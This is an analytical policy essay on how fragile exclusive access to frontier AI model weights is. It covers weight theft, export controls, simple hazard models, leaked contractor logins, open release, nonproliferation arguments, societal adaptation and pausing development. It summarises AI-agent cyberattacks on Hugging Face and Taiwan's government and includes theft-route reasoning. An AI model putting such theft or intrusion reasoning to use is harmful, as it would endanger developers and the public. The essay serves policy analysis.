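The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and supporters of these controls can reasonably argue that they limit what a Chinese thief could do. Eight chips run one copy of a model like Large 4, but a country would need far more for its companies, army and laboratories to use it. Suppose a state can spare 100,000 suitable chips and each group of eight runs 20 agents at once (all the figures in this example are invented). It could run 250,000 agents, or 25,000 with a tenth as many chips.

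For some purposes, 25,000 agents would be plenty. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, and an intelligence service that wanted to break into one ministry might manage with fewer. Chinese companies already run very large models of their own, so they would need no new kind of hardware to run a stolen one. A thief could also compress the model, smuggle in chips or rent them abroad. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, which would leave a great deal of it outside the frontier companies' control.

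Export controls may make theft more attractive, because a country that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model has more reason to steal one. But the same shortage would limit what it could do with the model afterwards. Export controls therefore seem fairly good at limiting how widely a state uses a stolen model, though poor at preventing it from using one at all. That limit helps more if the main danger comes from using the model for very large amounts of work than if it comes from a few well-chosen attacks.

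### How a copy loses its value

A stolen copy keeps its capabilities while the alternatives improve. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than three months after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its predecessor, Argon. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Carbon looked like a large leap, although nobody outside Google could use it yet.

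Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the best models two years from now will have used about 25 times as much training compute as a frontier model stolen today. Large training runs are also becoming common. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

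For someone who only wants the model's abilities, a stolen copy is most valuable until an open-weight model can do the same things, which has recently taken about four to seven months on most estimates. If the lag is six months and a cap on outgoing data stretches the transfer to 105 days, as it would for Large 4 at 10 gigabytes a day, the thief has about 78 days left, and getting the model to run would take some of those. Slowing a theft can therefore make it much less worthwhile, at least for criminals and companies that can wait for an open-weight equivalent.

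This reasoning may fail if the holder uses the copy for AI research. Newsit reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has warned about the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. Even if the copy only helps human researchers, the better methods and models they produce would remain after the copy was out of date.

The gain depends on how much of the work the copy can speed up. If it makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

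*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the copy does half of the work five times as fast. Then *S* is about 1.67, and the holder gets 20 months of research done in 12. The extra eight months would be longer than the usual open-weight lag. But even an infinitely fast copy could only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

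Much of that other half is likely to be experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A thief with far fewer chips would have more ideas than it could test, and export controls on chips would probably limit a stolen model the most here. The original developer would also be using the same model, or a newer one, with more chips. The thief might therefore progress faster than before but still not catch up unless its rivals slowed down.

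## Why exclusive access is fragile, and how strong the argument is

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until others have something as good, and the same is true of the developer it came from. Some people conclude that no company or government can keep a powerful AI capability to itself for long. The argument has five premises:

1. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.
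2. The owner has to stop every theft, but thieves need only one success.
3. Nobody can recall a lost copy.
4. Thieves can choose among many routes and many people who hold a copy or a login.
5. Rivals will reach the same capability through their own work even if nobody steals anything.

The premise about rivals is enough to show that exclusive access will end. The four premises about theft matter because theft could end it sooner.

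### How well the cases fit

| Premise | A case that supports it | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Copying leaves the original in place | The Americans identified Klaus Fuchs years after he passed on the bomb design | Thieves who resell API keys run up bills that victims soon notice |
| Thieves need only one success | One customer's employee leaked Miqu | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but neither company reports that they took private weights |
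| Nobody can recall a copy | LLaMA kept circulating after Meta's takedown notice | Anthropic cut off the contractors who were using Mythos Preview |
| Routes and holders are many | Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor | Few people at a frontier developer need to read the weights |
| Rivals catch up | Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack about three months after Mythos Preview | The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with a stolen design |

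The premise about recall applies to copied weights but not to logins. In the Fortune commentary *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, Schappert (2026) asks readers to imagine the fallout if criminals had got in instead of a group of enthusiasts. Criminals could have done more harm, but Anthropic could still have cut off their access.

The premise that a single success is enough holds for a complete theft, but not for breaking one defence. It also doesn't show how often thefts happen. Many museums have kept their best paintings for centuries, even though they too have to stop every thief.

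More evidence of catch-up came in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model. The report came less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, which is consistent with other estimates of the lag. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and "Mythos-class" is a loose term, since an open model can match a closed one on some hacking tasks and trail far behind on others.

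### A simple model of theft and catch-up

How much a theft matters depends on how long the developer would otherwise have had the capability to itself. The following model illustrates this with invented inputs, so its results are not forecasts.

Let *h* be the hazard, the rate at which thefts occur per year, and let *L* be the catch-up lag in years. If the hazard is constant, the chance that nobody has stolen the model after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The chance of a theft before rivals catch up is therefore

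1 − e^(−*hL*).

Adding up the chance of still having exclusive access at each moment until *L* gives the expected exclusive time:

(1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*.

Suppose there are five ways to steal the weights: hacking in from outside, recruiting an employee, going through a cloud host, compromising a supplier, and taking a trusted partner's copy. If each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that the weights stay safe all year is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The corresponding hazard rate is −5 ln(0.95), or about 0.256 per year.

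| Catch-up lag | Chance of theft before catch-up | Expected exclusive time | Time gained by halving the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 3.8 months | 2.5 days |
| 1 year | 23% | 10.6 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 years | 54% | 2.1 years | Almost 5 months |

Theft shortens exclusive access most when rivals need a long time to catch up. The developer loses about five days on average if rivals need four months, but about eleven months if they need three years. The five-day average combines a 92% chance of losing no time with an 8% chance of losing about two months.

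With a four-month lag, halving the risk of theft adds less than three days to the developer's expected exclusive time. If rivals took one month longer to catch up, it would gain almost four weeks. A developer that cares only about the length of its head start should therefore worry more about what can speed up its rivals, such as distillation and stolen methods, than about theft of the weights. If blocking distillation and the theft of methods stretched the lag from four months to six, the expected exclusive time would rise from 3.8 months to 5.6.

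The risks may not be independent. If all five routes depended on one shared weakness, so that either all of them worked or none did, the chance of a theft would be 5% instead of 23% in one year, and 14% instead of 54% over three years. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one theft because the successes tend to occur together. However, a developer that discovers a shared weakness should usually raise its estimate for every route that depends on it. A flaw at a cloud company that rents computers to several developers could also expose all of their models at once.

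The model leaves out repeated theft. An intruder who stays in the network and steals each new AI model as soon as it is ready could leave the developer with no exclusive access at all. The model also treats every month alike, although a single month of unobserved use by a hostile state could matter more than a year of use by hobbyists.

### Forty logins

A restricted model may have many authorised users. If 40 organisations each have an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use their access, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion in June 2026, the chance would be about 87%. A developer could therefore expect a leak even after vetting each organisation carefully.

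But these losses are temporary. If each one lasts two weeks before the developer discovers and stops it, there would be about six days of unauthorised use a year on average across 40 organisations. If one of them held a copy of the weights and lost it, the unauthorised use could continue indefinitely. A developer that wants many defenders to use a restricted model therefore has a good reason to give them logins and keep the weights itself.

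### Objections to the argument

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of closed frontier weights, which is some evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose five companies have each guarded a frontier model for three years, giving 15 company-years. If every theft became public and the hazard were 0.2 per company per year, the chance of seeing no thefts would be only 5% (e^(−15 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05), which would suggest that the model's figure of 0.256 is too high. But if only one theft in four became public, the hazard would have to be about 0.8 for the same record to be this unlikely, so the record would be much weaker evidence against 0.256. We can't tell from the publicly known cases which disclosure rate is closer to the truth.

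Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies have infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence beyond his word, and even if he is right, the spies may not have access to the weights. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the defence industry, which would shrink the pool of researchers the companies can recruit.

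Security can also improve. The Financial Times' report that OpenAI and Anthropic are not adequately protected against major states may be less solid than it seemed. Anthropic said that RAND made the underlying assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). RAND did not respond to Reuters' questions. An outside assessment could miss serious flaws as well as good defences that a company keeps secret.

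The same story describes a New York Times report that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching government networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks. If the report is right, intelligence agencies have again failed to keep intruders out. Better security could still lower the hazard, which would be valuable if the lag is long.

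The objection that a thief would lack the hardware to run a stolen model is stronger for some uses than for others. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July attack on Taiwan's government that used no more than eight AI agents. Over four days they mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which reported the attack, could not identify the model behind it. Even a thief with few chips could run eight agents.

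Finally, a head start of a few months may be enough for defenders to fix the most dangerous flaws. By September 2026, vulnerability reports had reached record levels without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). This could be because defenders were using their head start well, but it could also be because attackers didn't yet have good enough models or victims hadn't yet discovered the attacks.

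There is some evidence that particular attackers have become more active. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 tracked a few groups, while Martin wrote about attacks in general, so both could be right.

A head start also helps only if defenders can keep up with the flaws that AI finds. According to Schappert, more than 250 security leaders helped shape a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. They thought the main difficulty was no longer finding flaws but deciding which ones mattered and fixing those in time. Users also need time to install each fix, as the damage from EternalBlue showed.

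### Guarding AI like weapons material

If exclusive access is fragile, whoever has it should at least plan for the day it ends. More ambitious policies need additional premises.

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed one such policy. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious actors, much as governments try to keep weapons material from them. Their plan would track advanced chips, lock down access to the weights of dangerous models, and add safeguards against misuse. Between great powers, they expect deterrence instead, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

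Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is the most direct criticism of the plan. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach each year, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for a particular attack, and she thinks that what takes a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

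She illustrates the problem by imagining a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A policy of denying everyone a fixed AI capability would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year.

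This argument is strong against denying access forever but weak against guarding weights for a limited time. Toner accepts that distinction. She supports keeping frontier models private for a while, and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. She also thinks export controls on chips can more realistically limit who builds frontier models than stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

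Heavy security for model weights is therefore worth the cost if a thief could do enough harm before others catch up. That is plausible if the model is far ahead of the rest, or if the thief is a state that wants to use the newest model unobserved. It is much less plausible if anyone will be able to download an equivalent model next month.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. They say that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint and probably delays the spread of capabilities by only a few months. A government that enforced it seriously would have to restrict open-weight models and access to capable closed ones, and might end up deciding which research people could publish. A single discovery that made training much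 cheaper could then undo the effort, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on the restrictions instead of preparing.

They compare such restrictions to America's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a useful warning about government overreach. But the case for restricting a model that can break into computers is stronger, because it also helps people attack others, whereas encryption mainly protects its users.

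### Releasing models openly

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion and favour open release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both sides agree a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Amodei sees that as a danger, while supporters of release value it because no single company can then decide who uses the models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers of a few proprietary systems controlling what people read and watch are considerably greater than those of misused open models.

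The fragility of exclusive access doesn't show that LeCun is right. Expecting a dangerous model to leak eventually is no reason to publish it today. If it leaks in six months, defenders will still have had those six months to prepare.

A better argument is that a model may already have been stolen in secret. If a hostile intelligence service has it, withholding it from hospitals and power companies leaves them without a tool their attacker can use. Wider access would help these defenders without giving that attacker anything new, but it would also help other attackers. Developers could provide this access through revocable logins, so the argument favours sharing access broadly with defenders over publishing the weights.

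Restricting access too unpredictably also has drawbacks. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that sudden government suspensions may lead companies and allied governments to choose Chinese models instead. It mentions that the share price of a Chinese AI developer under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after Washington suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The increase is some evidence for this, but share prices can rise for many reasons.

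The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is mainly about publishing code and research, not about stolen weights. Software and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The paper argues that sharing them would spread the benefits at little cost and make it less likely that a small group could monopolise advanced AI.

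Bostrom worried mainly about the effect of openness on competition. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mostly in their computing power and data, and the leader has less room to slow down. He imagined a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If its lead is shorter, a less careful competitor may overtake it. Open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier by about four to seven months, so a developer might not have six months to spare even if nobody stole anything.

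Theft reduces the leader's room just as openness does, but without the main benefits of openness. Outsiders can examine a published method and suggest ways to make it safer, but a state that has secretly stolen a method is unlikely to invite such scrutiny. Bostrom also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same template may share the same flaws. Stolen copies would be an extreme example, since their weights are identical.

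He favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Krakovna (2016), discussing the paper and the wider debate in *Clopen AI*, similarly asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. This seems more sensible than treating openness as a single choice, because publishing a safety test and publishing a model's weights have very different consequences.

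### Building up society's defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that controls also block beneficial uses. It urges governments to complement those controls with adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. She suggests using this time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, and expand screening of synthetic DNA orders.

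This conclusion comes closest to following from the fragility of exclusive access. Better hospital defences help whether attackers steal, distil or download a model, and even if they don't use AI at all. But the conclusion also assumes that adequate defences exist and that people can put them in place in time.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes that AI systems learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anomalies before people notice them. That may work well against some network intrusions, but it is less clear what such a system could do about a new virus that is already spreading.

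Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic partly because of the history of software testing. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been among those finding flaws faster than any human could. Defenders adopted these tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

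Bostrom gives the clearest reason to doubt that defence will always succeed. He describes a future in which engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap but protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. If enough independent groups could make one, somebody would probably release it eventually. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those. Their reply is persuasive for current technology, but it wouldn't hold if those requirements became easy to meet.

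Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. In that case, the fragility of exclusive access would still be a reason to build better defences, but not evidence that society can build them in time. Delaying wide access by even a few more months would then be more valuable, so guarding weights and building defences are better seen as complementary.

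### Slowing development

The fragility of exclusive access gives some support to slowing development, provided that the leading developers and countries do it together. A model can't leak before it is built, and if security and public defences take years to improve while models improve every few months, slower development would give both more time to catch up.

It also makes slowing down alone riskier. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued from a similar estimate that "every month counts". If a country has only a short lead, a long pause could use it up.

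The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects more broadly that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't rein in AI. That standard is too high, because an agreement can be worthwhile even if it only slows a technology's spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though the treaty isn't the only reason. The better objection is that governments can monitor uranium more easily than software.

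How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing alone also depends on how rivals catch up. 80,000 Hours argues that although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, Chinese companies keep pace partly because they can use American chips. If Washington could restrict those chips effectively, a pause might shrink its lead less than Sacks feared.

Copying matters for the same reason. Suppose American developers have a lead of six and a half months and pause for three. If Chinese companies can progress at their usual speed without copying, the lead shrinks to three and a half months. If half of their progress depends on copying new American models (an invented share), they might gain only a month and a half during the pause, leaving a lead of five months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the true share, so people who are confident that a pause would give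 China the lead are assuming they know how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.
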